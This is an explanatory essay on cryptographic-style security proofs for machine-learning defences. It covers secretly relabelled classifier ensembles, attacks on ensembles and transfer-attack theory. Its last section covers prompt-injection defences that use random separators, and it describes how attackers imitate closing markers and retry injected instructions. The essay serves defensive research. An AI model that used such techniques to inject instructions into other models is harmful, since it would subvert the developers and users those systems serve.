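# Negligible-probability security claims for machine-learning defences: their assumptions and how to check them

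## What a negligible-probability theorem says

An attacker may alter an image slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, plant instructions in a web page that a language model will read, or query a model until its answers reveal its training data. Most defences against such attacks rest on experiments in which the designers try the attacks they know and report how often each one works. A smaller number come with a theorem stating that, under certain assumptions, every attack in a given class succeeds with only "negligible" probability. The form of these theorems and most of their vocabulary come from cryptography, where researchers have argued for decades about what such theorems are worth.

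### Negligible functions and the security parameter

In cryptographic theory, a cipher is a family of ciphers, one for each value of a number called the security parameter, which is often the key length in bits. Increasing this number makes attacks harder, but it also makes keys longer and encryption slower (Boneh and Shoup, *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, 2017).

An attacker's chance of success, f(n), depends on the security parameter n. It is negligible if it shrinks faster than the reciprocal of every polynomial in n, that is, if for every c > 0 there is some n₀ such that f(n) < 1/nᶜ for all n ≥ n₀. Of the three functions below, only the last is negligible.

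| n | 1/n² | 1/n¹⁰ | 2⁻ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00098 |
| 40 | 0.00063 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 128 | 0.000061 | 8.5 × 10⁻²² | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |

The definition of negligible concerns only what happens in the long run, so a negligible function can exceed a non-negligible one for some values of n. In the middle row, at n = 40, the non-negligible 1/n¹⁰ is almost ten thousand times smaller than the negligible 2⁻ⁿ. From n = 59 onward, 2⁻ⁿ is smaller. Boneh and Shoup list 1/n¹⁰⁰ among their non-negligible functions, although at n = 128 it equals 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, which is far too small to matter in practice. Conversely, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but useless as a bound on a probability until n passes 1,000.

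Calling an attacker's success probability "negligible" does not bound it at the particular value of the security parameter n used in deployment. In cryptography, the designer can usually make the probability small enough by choosing a longer key. In a machine-learning defence, n may be the number of categories a classifier distinguishes or the number of models that vote, and the designer often cannot increase it.

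### Games and reductions

A theorem about attacks must define precisely what counts as a successful attack, and cryptographers do this with a game. Shoup (2004) describes the usual form. An attacker plays against a benign program, the challenger, which draws the secrets and answers the attacker's questions. The attacker wins if a specified event occurs. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker wins with a probability very close to a stated target, such as 0 for forging a signature or 1/2 for guessing a hidden coin flip. An attacker is conventionally called efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

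For example, a login system might give each of q users a random n-bit password x and store only h(x), where h is a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse). In the game, the challenger draws the q passwords and gives the attacker the q stored values. The attacker wins by producing any string that h maps to one of them.

Now suppose that some program A wins this game with probability ε. Anyone who has A can build a second program, B, that reverses h:

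1. B receives a value y and has to find a string that h maps to y.
2. B puts y in a random place on a list of q values. It fills the other places with values that it computes from passwords of its own.
3. B runs A on the list. The list has exactly the same statistics as a list in the real game, so A breaks some account with probability ε.
4. Nothing on the list marks the place of y, so the broken account is the one holding y at least one time in q.

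B therefore reverses h with probability at least ε/q. If reversing h is hard, ε/q must be tiny, and so must ε.

This kind of argument is called a reduction. It assumes the hardness of h and shows that the login system adds no weakness beyond the factor q. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) gives the example of AES, the standard cipher, on which hundreds of protocols depend. A reduction splits the claim that one such protocol is secure into a conjecture about AES and a proof about everything else, which greatly simplifies the work of people looking for attacks. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) similarly reduces the security of an image classifier to an unproved assumption about a simpler classifier, which is easier to test.

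Defining the game is harder in machine learning, because it is less obvious what the attacker wants and may do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists what a threat model has to specify, including whether the attacker needs one specific error or any error, whether the attacker can read the model's internals or only ask it to label inputs, and how many times, and whether an altered image must look identical to the original or merely unsuspicious. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright filter. The viewers do not mind these visible changes, so a theorem about invisible changes to an image does not apply to this attacker.

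Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who has already seen the attacker's method can collect samples of it and train against them. But the defender normally deploys first, which gives the attacker time to study the defence before choosing a method.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

The factor q in the login example shows the difference between two kinds of guarantee. An asymptotic guarantee concerns the limit of large n. It still holds if q grows only polynomially in n because, as Purdue University's *Computational Security* notes, a negligible function multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. The drawback, according to the same lecture, is that the theorem offers little guidance on how large n should be.

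Concrete security states bounds as explicit numbers. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every attacker who computes for at most t steps succeeds with probability at most ε. Suppose that, within some fixed number of steps, nobody can reverse h with probability above 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion). With 2²⁰ accounts (about a million), the reduction then guarantees only that an attacker breaks into at least one account with probability at most 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million). Cryptographers call this loss, here a factor of 2²⁰, a tightness gap.

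A lecture from George Mason University considers a (2¹²⁰, 2⁻⁴⁰)-secure cipher. A machine performing 2⁶⁰ operations a second since the big bang would have gained an advantage of less than one in a trillion against it. An example from Purdue limits the computation to 2⁶⁰ processor cycles, which would take nine years on one 4 GHz processor and under a minute on the fastest supercomputer of 2017.

A product can be breakable even if the asymptotic theorem behind its security is sound. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) gives the example of "export-grade" cryptography in the 1990s. To stop companies from selling strong encryption abroad, the US government mandated short keys for theoretically secure designs and did not need to tamper with the designs themselves.

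### What the theorems assume

By convention, a designer may count only the key as secret. This rule, called Kerckhoffs's principle, is the modern form of one that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole apparatus. The key can be the secret because a machine draws it at random, which means we can count the possibilities in a theorem, and because its owner can quickly replace it if it leaks. By contrast, nobody can say how probable it is that an attacker will guess, buy or infer a system's design. Shi and colleagues follow the principle, giving the attacker everything except the random choices made when the classifier was set up.

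Even with that settled, a theorem about a machine-learning defence needs further premises, of five kinds.

- Computational hardness: some mathematical problem takes too long to solve, as in the proofs that certain watermarks in generated text are undetectable.
- The attacker's knowledge and queries: the attacker lacks a particular secret, or can ask only a limited number or type of questions, as in prompt-injection defences that depend on a hidden string.
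- Independent failures: one model's failure on an input gives no information about whether another model fails on it, as in schemes where several language models vote.
- The behaviour of a trained model: the network does what the proof needs it to do, such as responding unpredictably to an altered image, as in the classifier of Shi and colleagues.
- Agreement between the proof and the running code: the program carries out the procedure that the proof analyses, as in software for training models privately on personal data.

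Cryptographers have long experience with hardness assumptions, and some painful experience with code that doesn't match the proof. The assumptions about independence and trained models are mostly new, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

### Why testing cannot confirm the number

Experiments cannot directly establish that a probability is negligible. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials (n now counts trials) is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher success rate would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate when every trial fails. Three hundred failures in a row support a rate below 1%, and three thousand support a rate below 0.1%.

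When the attack sometimes works, the usual tool for estimating its success rate is the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, introduced in 1934. The interval includes a success rate if, at that rate, there is at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of successes or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or fewer. For five successes in 1,000 trials, it runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. For no successes in n trials, its upper end is near 3.7/n, slightly above the 3/n bound, because it splits its 5% allowance for error between the two ends.

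Supporting a rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ by testing takes about 3.3 trillion trials without a successful attack. At a thousand trials a second, that would take more than a century, and testing is infeasible for a rate of 2⁻¹²⁸.

The bigger problem is that the century of testing would cover only one attack. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* gives the standard definition of a scheme's insecurity as a maximum over all attack algorithms that use no more than a given amount of resources. A test estimates the success rate of one algorithm, usually one the defender chose, and a real attacker can choose another. Boneh and Shoup (2016) write in the preface to an earlier draft of their textbook that no amount of unit testing will uncover a security vulnerability.

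Testing is much more useful against the premises. If an attack within the theorem's scope succeeds 5% of the time, over enough trials to rule out luck, then either a premise is false or the proof is wrong. Many premises also involve ordinary numbers that a modest experiment can bound. Suppose each of forty filters misses a given attack half the time. If they fail independently, the attack passes all forty with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. A few hundred trials would confirm each filter's miss rate well enough. But if one attack in a thousand has some property that defeats every filter, the true joint failure rate is about a billion times the claimed one, and three thousand trials would very probably reveal such a case. If three thousand trials revealed none, the experiment would support a joint failure rate below 0.1%. Getting from there to 2⁻⁴⁰ would still depend on the independence assumption.

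### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers disagree sharply about how much confidence a security proof should give. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes started the best-known round of this debate in 2004 with *Another look at "provable security"*, which called the theorem-proof paradigm "often of limited relevance" to the security of real systems. Their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), collects fifteen years of failures and groups them by where the problem arose.

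Sometimes a proof is correct but concerns a different system from the one in use. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a "rigorous proof of security" for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that was effective on all Bluetooth implementations and yielded the shared key in a quarter of attempts. Each device sends the other the two coordinates of a point on a curve. Lindell's proof covered a version that checked both coordinates, but the actual standard checked only one.

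In another case, the assumption failed. Researchers proposed a public-key scheme with parameters that supposedly gave at least 80 bits of security, meaning an attack should take around 2⁸⁰ operations. Others solved the new mathematical problem the scheme relied on and recovered private keys in 5 and 30 minutes. Some proofs were themselves wrong. Koblitz and Menezes list ten important ones, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences. The error in the proof for OAEP, a widely used padding method for encryption, went unnoticed for seven years.

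A correct proof can also guarantee almost nothing at practical sizes. The signature scheme MQDSS had an asymptotic security proof and parameters chosen for a 128-bit security level. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations, about eight billion times fewer than the 2¹²⁸ claimed. Their attack takes exponential time, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

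Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory under attack, had replied heatedly to the first paper in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006). He argues that rigour matters more in cryptography than anywhere else, because an attacker will push a system into states that its designer never imagined. The designer's intuition is a poor guide to security because what matters is what the attacker thinks of. People can also judge a simple assumption, such as the existence of functions that are hard to reverse, far better than the bare claim that a complicated system is secure.

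Goldreich blames many failures on definitions. If a cipher is defined as secure when nobody can recover its key, then a "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged can be validly proved secure. *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a post on the theorist Richard Lipton's blog, describes a real case. The developer of a supposedly leak-proof operating system had a formula meant to express its security, but the formula was a theorem of set theory, true of any function, so proving it would not show that the system was secure.

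Goldreich and his critics Koblitz and Menezes agree on more than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole categories of attack and help testers decide where else to look. They object to the word "proof" because it leads outsiders to mistake a conditional statement for a certainty. Goldreich treats polynomial time as only a convention and regrets that so many people ignore how efficient a reduction is in concrete terms. Their usual positions are reversed on the random oracle model, in which a proof treats a real hash function as if it gave perfectly random answers. Goldreich wants people to stop using the model to judge security, while Koblitz and Menezes find no convincing evidence that it has ever failed outside contrived examples.

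Neither side gives a failure rate. Koblitz and Menezes count failures among schemes with proofs, but don't say how many such schemes there are or how schemes without proofs have fared. Goldreich asserts that schemes built on intuition have failed "way more often", but gives no figures. The record shows that a published proof can coexist with a practical attack for most of a decade, but not that designers would have done better without proofs. The Bluetooth case suggests the opposite, since a proof about the actual standard would have had to deal with the missing coordinate.

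Judson and Feigenbaum focus on the simplified models, unproved assumptions and numerical parameters that accompany proofs. They worry that these look like settled mathematics to anyone outside the field, when some are guesses and others are policy choices. Their best example is the parameter that trades privacy against accuracy in the US Census Bureau's 2020 statistics. The Bureau set it to 19.61, a choice that no calculation could show to be wrong.

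They also distinguish between two kinds of assumption, which matters for machine learning. "Separable" assumptions concern a specific object, and people can examine them without knowing how they will be used. One example is the assumption that a given mathematical problem is hard. Other assumptions, such as those about what an attacker can do or whether a data set represents the world, make sense only in a particular deployment. Separable assumptions can still be false. During the US government's competition for ciphers that resist quantum computers, Ward Beullens broke the signature scheme Rainbow over a weekend on a laptop, after its designers had raised its parameters in response to earlier attacks. Researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, on a laptop within a day, and soon afterwards within an hour. But the assumptions stayed fixed while rival teams attacked them, and neither scheme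 became a standard.

Few outsiders have a reason to spend years attacking a premise about a trained model. Such a premise might be that a certain network responds unpredictably to altered images, or that three particular language models fail independently. It applies only to those models on a certain range of inputs, so any confidence gained from testing it does not carry over to the next model. If the vendor retrains the network, somebody has to measure its behaviour again.

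## An image classifier built from secretly relabelled models

The image classifier that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2019 depends on a premise of this kind. They designed it to stop transfer attacks, in which an attacker trains their own model, alters an image until that model mislabels it, and submits the altered image to the real system. Transfer attacks often work because separately trained networks tend to share weaknesses. Shi and colleagues try to prevent this overlap by training their networks on tasks that the attacker doesn't know.

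### How the classifier works

Suppose a system must sort images into N classes. The designer flips a coin for each class to assign it to group +1 or −1, then trains a network to tell which group an image belongs to. One network might learn to separate frogs, ships, cats and trucks from everything else. The designer does this M times with fresh coin flips. Each class then has a codeword, a string of M signs that records its group each time.

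To classify an image, the system runs all M networks and gets another string of M signs. It finds the class whose codeword differs from this string in the fewest places. The system outputs that class if the number of differences is below rM, where r is a threshold the designer sets, and abstains otherwise.

Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri used codewords like these in the 1990s to correct the ordinary mistakes of binary classifiers. Shi and colleagues draw the codewords at random, keep them secret and add the option to abstain. Two random codewords differ in about half their places. To make the system classify a cat as a ship, an attacker must therefore flip the outputs of nearly all of the roughly M/2 networks that put cats and ships in different groups, without changing the rest. If the attacker flips only some of them, the output string is far from every codeword and the system abstains.

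The threshold must exceed a single network's error rate on ordinary images, or the system will abstain on honest users' pictures. But a higher threshold gives the attacker more room for error.

### What the attacker may do

The attacker knows the training images, the training algorithm and everything else about the system except the coin flips. They receive one correctly classified image and a set of allowed alterations, such as changing every pixel by at most a small amount. They win if the system gives the altered image a wrong label, and lose if it abstains.

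Before choosing the alteration, the attacker may send the system Q images and see the answers. These queries are non-adaptive, meaning the attacker fixes all of them before seeing any answer. This is a serious restriction. Shi and colleagues note that attacks which search along the boundary between two classes need at least 10,000 queries, each depending on the answers so far. Another common attack trains a substitute model on the system's answers, and the standard software for it uses ten rounds of queries, while the theorem covers only one.

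Other secret-key defences have the same weakness. *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks* had already used a secret key to defend image classifiers, following Kerckhoffs's principle. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) points out that a key stops attackers who need to calculate how the network responds to each pixel, but not those who learn by querying the system, because they don't need the key.

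Keys can also leak. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), an ensemble of four models with separate keys stayed accurate under attack when the attacker knew one of the keys. The theorem of Shi and colleagues does not cover partial leaks, although leaking the coin flips of one network in a thousand would presumably matter little.

### The premise and the theorem

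The premise concerns a single network. For an image of true class y and a target class t, consider only the splits that put y and t in different groups. The attacker chooses an alteration without querying the network. The designer flips the coins for the other N − 2 classes only after that choice. Let δ be the probability, over those flips, that the alteration does not change the network's answer.

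Assumption 1 in the paper is that, for every allowed alteration and every c > 0, δ is at least 1/Nᶜ once N is large enough. Any constant δ, such as 0.1, satisfies this, but a failure rate of 1/N does not, because it falls below 1/Nᶜ for c = 1/2. The assumption does not limit the attacker's computing power, so it does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

Theorem 4 links this premise to the whole system. If some attack beats the ensemble with probability ε, then it yields an alteration that fools a random single network with a failure rate below

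2(r + √(ln(1/ε) / 2M)).

Turned around, if every alteration has a failure rate of at least δ, and r is less than δ/2, then an attack on the ensemble succeeds with probability

ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

The proof is a reduction like the one for the login system, and it goes as follows.

1. Start with one network that the attacker is not allowed to query. Anyone can train M − 1 others from the public data, using their own coin flips, and so build the rest of an ensemble around it.
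2. Run the ensemble attack and answer its Q queries with the M − 1 home-made networks alone. The answers match those of the full ensemble unless the missing vote would have been decisive, which requires the string of signs to sit exactly at the edge of the threshold.
3. Shi and colleagues calculate that this is exponentially unlikely. The answers then reveal nothing about any one network's coin flips, and the attacker's final alteration is independent of them.
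4. Fix a target class t. In about half of the splits, y and t share a group, and the proof concedes those places to the attacker. In the other half the network's answer has to flip, which fails with probability at least δ. Each of the M places therefore disagrees with the target's codeword with probability at least δ/2, independently of the others.
5. The expected number of disagreements is at least Mδ/2, and the attacker needs it to be below Mr. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent events strays from its average, gives the bound.

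The advantage of step 4 is that the designer's coin flips guarantee that the networks fail independently, which many ensemble defences have to assume. Once the altered image is fixed, each network's response depends only on its own flips. The remaining assumption is about how often a typical network resists, and a large M turns even a modest δ into a tiny ε.

### Two problems in the appendix

The calculation in step 3 divides the number of strings at the edge of the threshold by the number of possible strings, 2ᴹ⁻¹. This assumes that a query's string is unrelated to any class's codeword. But an ordinary photograph of a ship produces a string close to the codeword for ships, because the networks are accurate.

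Suppose there are 1,000 networks that each misjudge 4% of ordinary images independently, and the threshold is r = 0.05. An ordinary image produces about 40 disagreements with its own codeword, give or take six, and the system abstains at 50 or more. The chance that the other 999 networks produce exactly 49 disagreements, so that the missing vote determines whether the system abstains, is about 2%. The formula in the appendix gives less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ for the same probability.

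The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who queries ordinary images, which is the first thing most attackers would try. This gap doesn't amount to an attack, since a decisive vote leaks very little about the coin flips. If the attacker makes no queries, steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary and the rest of the argument stands, so the theorem is properly proved only for pure transfer attacks.

The other problem, which is easier to fix, is that the appendix introduces a factor of N − 1 but leaves it out of the final bound. The factor is needed because the attacker may aim for any of the N − 1 wrong classes, so the probability in step 5 has to be multiplied by that number. The table gives the bound for 1,000 networks and r = 0.05, with and without the factor.

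| δ | Published bound | With the factor, N = 10 | With the factor, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.20 | 0.0067 | 0.061 | no guarantee |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.10 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

At δ = 0.3, the designer can offset the factor by training about 110 more networks for ten classes, or 345 more for a thousand. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose upper bound on the attacker's chance of success. A sharper inequality puts the chance of hitting one target class at δ = 0.3 below 10⁻²².

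The guarantee depends far more on δ than on either correction, so δ needs to be measured well. The published bound on the attacker's chance of success is two in a billion at δ = 0.3, but at δ = 0.1 there is no guarantee. At δ = 0.1, the altered image's string can differ from the target's codeword in as few as 50 places on average. The threshold is also 50, so the attack could succeed about half the time. Below δ = 0.1, adding networks can weaken the defence because it makes the attacker's success more predictable.

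### The CIFAR-10 test

Shi and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained 40 networks on random splits and used an ordinary ten-class network as the attacker's substitute. For each test image and each target class, they computed alterations that changed each pixel value by at most 8, using projected gradient descent and a variant with momentum. Both methods repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the substitute's error. They then counted how many of the 40 networks' outputs changed.

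For most pairs of classes, enough networks resisted to satisfy the premise. When the target class was "frog", however, many images were vulnerable, and deer altered to look like frogs had the highest average success rate of any pair. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs differ so much from the other nine classes that each network builds "a kind of frog detector", whichever classes the coin flips group with frogs. An alteration that triggers the detector in one network would then trigger it in nearly all of them.

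The paper concludes that the assumption holds for most class pairs. This is true but not enough, because the attacker wins with any wrong label and can choose which one to target. For any picture of a deer, dog or ship, the attacker can choose frog. The theorem gives no protection to the images that are vulnerable to that target, even if the assumption holds for the other eight.

The sample is also small, because only splits that separate the true class from the target count, which leaves about 20 of the 40 networks for each pair. Suppose an alteration fails against 6 of those 20, an apparent δ of 0.3. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.12 to 0.54. With 1,000 networks and r = 0.05, the bound gives a success probability above 0.8 at the lower end of that interval and about 10⁻⁴² at the upper end. If the alteration fools all 20, δ could still be anywhere from zero to 0.14. Each pair's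 average covers many test images, but adding more wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because they are all tested on the same 20 or so networks.

With ten classes, a tester could measure δ for a given alteration exactly instead of sampling. Ten coin flips have 1,024 outcomes, but reversing every flip gives the same network with its signs swapped, so only 512 splits are distinct. Of these, 256 separate any given pair of classes, and the tester could train a network on each.

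The attacker could do this too, since the training data and algorithm are public. An ensemble of 1,000 networks would contain about 86% of the 512 splits. At this size the coin flips hide very little, and the system is safe only if no single alteration fools most of the possible networks.

The two attacks didn't search for such an alteration. They were used to fool an ordinary ten-class network, and the result was then tested to see whether it carried over. The premise, however, covers every allowed alteration, including those an attacker would find by training on random splits. The two attacks are also so similar that using both doesn't give twice the evidence of using one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) criticises the evaluation of a different defence for relying on these same two methods and a third close relative, because if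 one fails, the others probably will too.

The assumption is about what happens when the number of classes, N, is large enough, but the test uses only N = 10. Shi and colleagues expect security to improve with more classes, which is plausible because the attacker would face more coin flips. They also want r to shrink in proportion to 1/N while still exceeding each network's ordinary error rate, so the networks must become more accurate as N grows. It isn't obvious that they would, since each network would have to divide more classes into two arbitrary groups.

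Shi and colleagues also attacked the whole ensemble, on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used ten rounds of queries, more than the theorem allows, and report good accuracy under attack when r is low. But the attacker's substitute was a simple two-layer network, and the alterations came from a one-step method, among the weakest available. Their measure of accuracy under attack also counts abstaining as a success, so a system that abstained on everything would score 100%. They also plot accuracy on ordinary images, which shows how much of that accuracy is lost when the threshold is low.

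### Attacks on related ensembles

The best-known attacks on ensembles built on similar ideas come from Tramèr and colleagues, who broke or badly weakened all thirteen published defences they studied, three of which were ensembles. In each case the attacker knew everything, including the networks' weights and any codewords, so these results do not contradict a theorem about hidden splits. They are still relevant to the broader hope that networks trained for different tasks, or trained to disagree, will not all be fooled by the same alteration.

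One of the three, by Verma and Swami, used error-correcting codewords much like those of Shi and colleagues, but without secrecy or abstention. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% when the attacker could change each pixel by half its range, which should be enough to ruin any image. They found that a chain of numerically unstable operations at the end of the system was disrupting the attacker's calculations without making the networks more robust. When they removed those operations from the attack, accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they made repeated attempts to push images into every wrong class.

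Another ensemble was trained with an extra term that rewarded its members for disagreeing about the wrong answers. Its reported accuracy of 48% was measured with attacks that ran for only ten steps. A larger step size cut this to 26%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Adding repeated attempts and a different kind of attack brought it to zero. The accuracy of the third ensemble, which mixed networks of different numerical precision, fell to 1.5%.

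*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested conditions closer to those Shi and colleagues have in mind. The attacker couldn't see inside the defence, but had some or all of the training data and could query the system for labels, train a copy and attack the copy. On CIFAR-10, the error-correcting ensemble did worse than an undefended network except when the attacker had only 1% of the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it did about seven percentage points better on average. The ensemble trained to disagree gave no real benefit on either dataset.

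A defence called Buffer Zones did much better in the same tests. Each of its networks applies a secret transformation to the image, and the system rejects the image unless all of them agree. Against one of the stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, the eight-network version handled 67 percentage points more of the altered images correctly than an undefended network, but lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. Mahmood and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the rejections, which leave the attacker with fewer labels to train a copy on. Their result gives some support to the design of Shi and colleagues, which also combines secrecy with a strict threshold, but it suggests that the abstentions may protect that design more than the codewords do.

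The design closest to the 2019 construction is in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023). It used random codewords and trained every binary network separately, whereas Verma and Swami had let groups of four share most of their layers. The attacker again knew everything, and the system never abstained. With 16 networks, accuracy under one strong attack was 1.4% when groups of four shared layers, 7.1% when pairs did, and 26.4% when all the networks were separate. Ordinary ensembles scored close to zero against the strongest attacks. So training networks separately on different splits makes them harder to fool together, as Shi and colleagues assumed, though nearly three quarters of the images were still misclassified.

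Against the strongest attack of the same type, accuracy was 25.0% with 32 separate networks and 23.6% with 64, even though the longer codewords could correct more errors. If an attacker's chances against each network were independent and low enough, accuracy should have risen steeply with the number of networks. Philippon and Gagné think that the longer codes gave the networks less distinct tasks. The theorem requires the attacker to choose the alteration before seeing the codewords, but this attacker chose it afterwards, so the result doesn't test the theorem.

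They also counted how many networks each attack fooled. When networks shared layers, the most common number of wrong signs was the minimum distance between two codewords, which suggests that the altered images produced strings at or near another class's codeword. Abstaining wouldn't have caught those. With 16 separate networks, the most common number was smaller, near the minimum needed to change the label. Many of those strings would have been far from any codeword, and a strict threshold would have rejected them. But the attackers had no threshold to get past, so they had no reason to aim closer to a codeword.

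Drawing new random numbers for every image doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* finds that ensembles which do this are easier to fool than a standard single network trained on altered images, and that the usual attacks had failed to reveal this. Shi and colleagues can't easily use that kind of training, because it makes each network less accurate on ordinary images, which raises r and weakens the bound.

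### When an attack transfers to everyone

These experiments don't settle whether a better secret or a better ensemble could stop transfer attacks in general. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) addresses that question by comparing the computing resources of attackers and defenders. Its 2026 revision proves that every learnable classification task has either an attack that works on all defenders with fewer resources than the attacker, or a defence that withstands all attackers with fewer resources than the defender.

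"Smaller" means quadratically smaller, so if one side has computing resources S, its opponents have less than about √S. A party with 10³⁰ operations, for example, would face opponents with less than about 10¹⁵. The attack must produce inputs, without seeing any model, such that every smaller defender gets a good share of them wrong and can't tell them from natural inputs. The defence publishes its model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, but keeps some random bits private. It must ensure that every smaller attacker either fails to fool the model or triggers the rule at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

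The proof treats the contest as a game, described by a table with a row for every small attacker and a column for every small defender. Each entry is the sum of the defender's chance of labelling correctly and its ability to tell that attacker's inputs from natural ones. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each side has a best random mixture of strategies, and the two mixtures lead to the same average score. A good approximation to either mixture needs only about √S of the small programs, each of size about √S, so the whole mixture has size about S, which explains the quadratic gap. If the average score is low, the attackers' mixture is an attack that transfers to every small defender, and if it is high, the defenders' mixture becomes the flagging rule.

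The guarantees are weak by the standards of a negligible-probability theorem. With one choice of parameters, the theorem guarantees only that the attack causes errors at least 10% of the time, the defence keeps errors below 25%, or the defence shifts the flagging rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't identify which kind of task image classification is, and it allows the attacker to submit any input, whereas Shi and colleagues allow only small changes to a given image.

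The theorem still matters for hidden randomness, because its small defenders may use private random bits and so include ensembles with secret splits. A transferable attack is built without access to the model, so hiding the model can't help against it. Gluch and colleagues build an example from public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. Each natural input contains its own label twice, once in plain view and once encrypted. The attacker encrypts one random label and displays another. The encrypted label is the correct answer, and no defender of limited size can read it or detect the mismatch, however many private random bits it uses.

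If no such attack exists, the theorem gives a defence whose model is public. The defence keeps secret only what it uses to decide which inputs to flag, including a coin flip that selects between two checks. So when one side has a quadratic advantage, concealing the classifier is either useless or unnecessary. But attackers and defenders of an image classifier usually have more similar resources, and for classification below the quadratic gap the question is open, so the premise of Shi and colleagues could still be true there.

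The proof doesn't carry over to generative tasks. One of the defence's two checks flags an input when the published model and the defenders' mixture disagree. In classification, a disagreement means at least one of them is wrong, but in a generative task both may be right, as with two different summaries of the same document.

Gluch and colleagues show that the result fails for generative tasks when the gap is just below quadratic, assuming that several cryptographic tools are secure. They construct a task based on a long calculation that has to be done step by step. Each input contains a certified point in the calculation, and a valid answer is any certified point sufficiently far beyond it. The attacker feeds a published model's answers back in as new questions until it reaches a point beyond anything the model was trained to handle. Encryption hides how far along an input is, so the defender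 can't flag it. But a defender who is allowed to compute after seeing the input can continue the calculation from there. The task therefore has no secure published model and no attack that beats every defender. It is still unknown whether every learnable generative task has one or the other when the gap is quadratic or larger.

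## Prompt-injection defences that rely on a secret

A language model receives its instructions and the text it has to work on, such as an email or a web page, in a single stream. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, and the model follows them.

Two defences from 2025 add a random string that the attacker can't see, much as Shi and colleagues hid their coin flips. It is easy to make such a string practically impossible to guess, but the defence works only if an attack fails when the attacker doesn't know the string, and that depends on how the language model behaves.

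### Random separators

Developers often put untrusted text between fixed markers, such as brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate the closing one, so that the text after it seems to come from the developer. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposes polymorphic prompt assembling, in which the system draws a pair of markers, called a separator, from a list for each request. The attacker may know the whole list but not which separator the system drew.

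Let n be the number of separators. The attacker guesses the right one with probability 1/n, and Wang and colleagues assume that a right guess always succeeds. After a wrong guess, the model may still follow the injected instructions, with probability P. The total chance of a breach is

1/n + ((n − 1)/n)P.

With P = 0.02, the total probability is 2.98% for a list of 100 separators and 2.0001% for a list of a million, so making the list ten thousand times longer removes only about one percentage point. The formula can also be written as P + (1 − P)/n, which never falls below P. The secret affects only the second term, and P depends on what the model does with hostile text between unfamiliar markers.

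An attacker can also keep trying. At 2% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much P depends on the model. They tested candidate separators against strong attacks, discarded the weak separators and had a language model generate variations on the rest. Long plain-text markers with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji separators never got P below 10%. A separator's effectiveness therefore depends on more than its unpredictability. The wording around the separator mattered even more. With GPT-3.5 and the same list of separators, five versions of the developer's instruction gave attack success rates from 21% to 95%.

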